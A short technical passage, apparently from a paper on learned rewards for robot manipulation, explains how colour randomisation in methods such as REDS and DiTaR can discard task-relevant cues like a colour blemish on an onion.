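Training a model to ignore appearance can also remove information that the task needs. REDS randomly alters the colours of its training images so that lighting has less effect on the reward. This is probably harmless for furniture assembly, but a blemish on an onion is often only a change of colour. DiTaR might also lose the blemish. If the instruction says only "put the onion in the bin", nothing in it indicates that the blemish matters, so the first code may store the blemish with the background.
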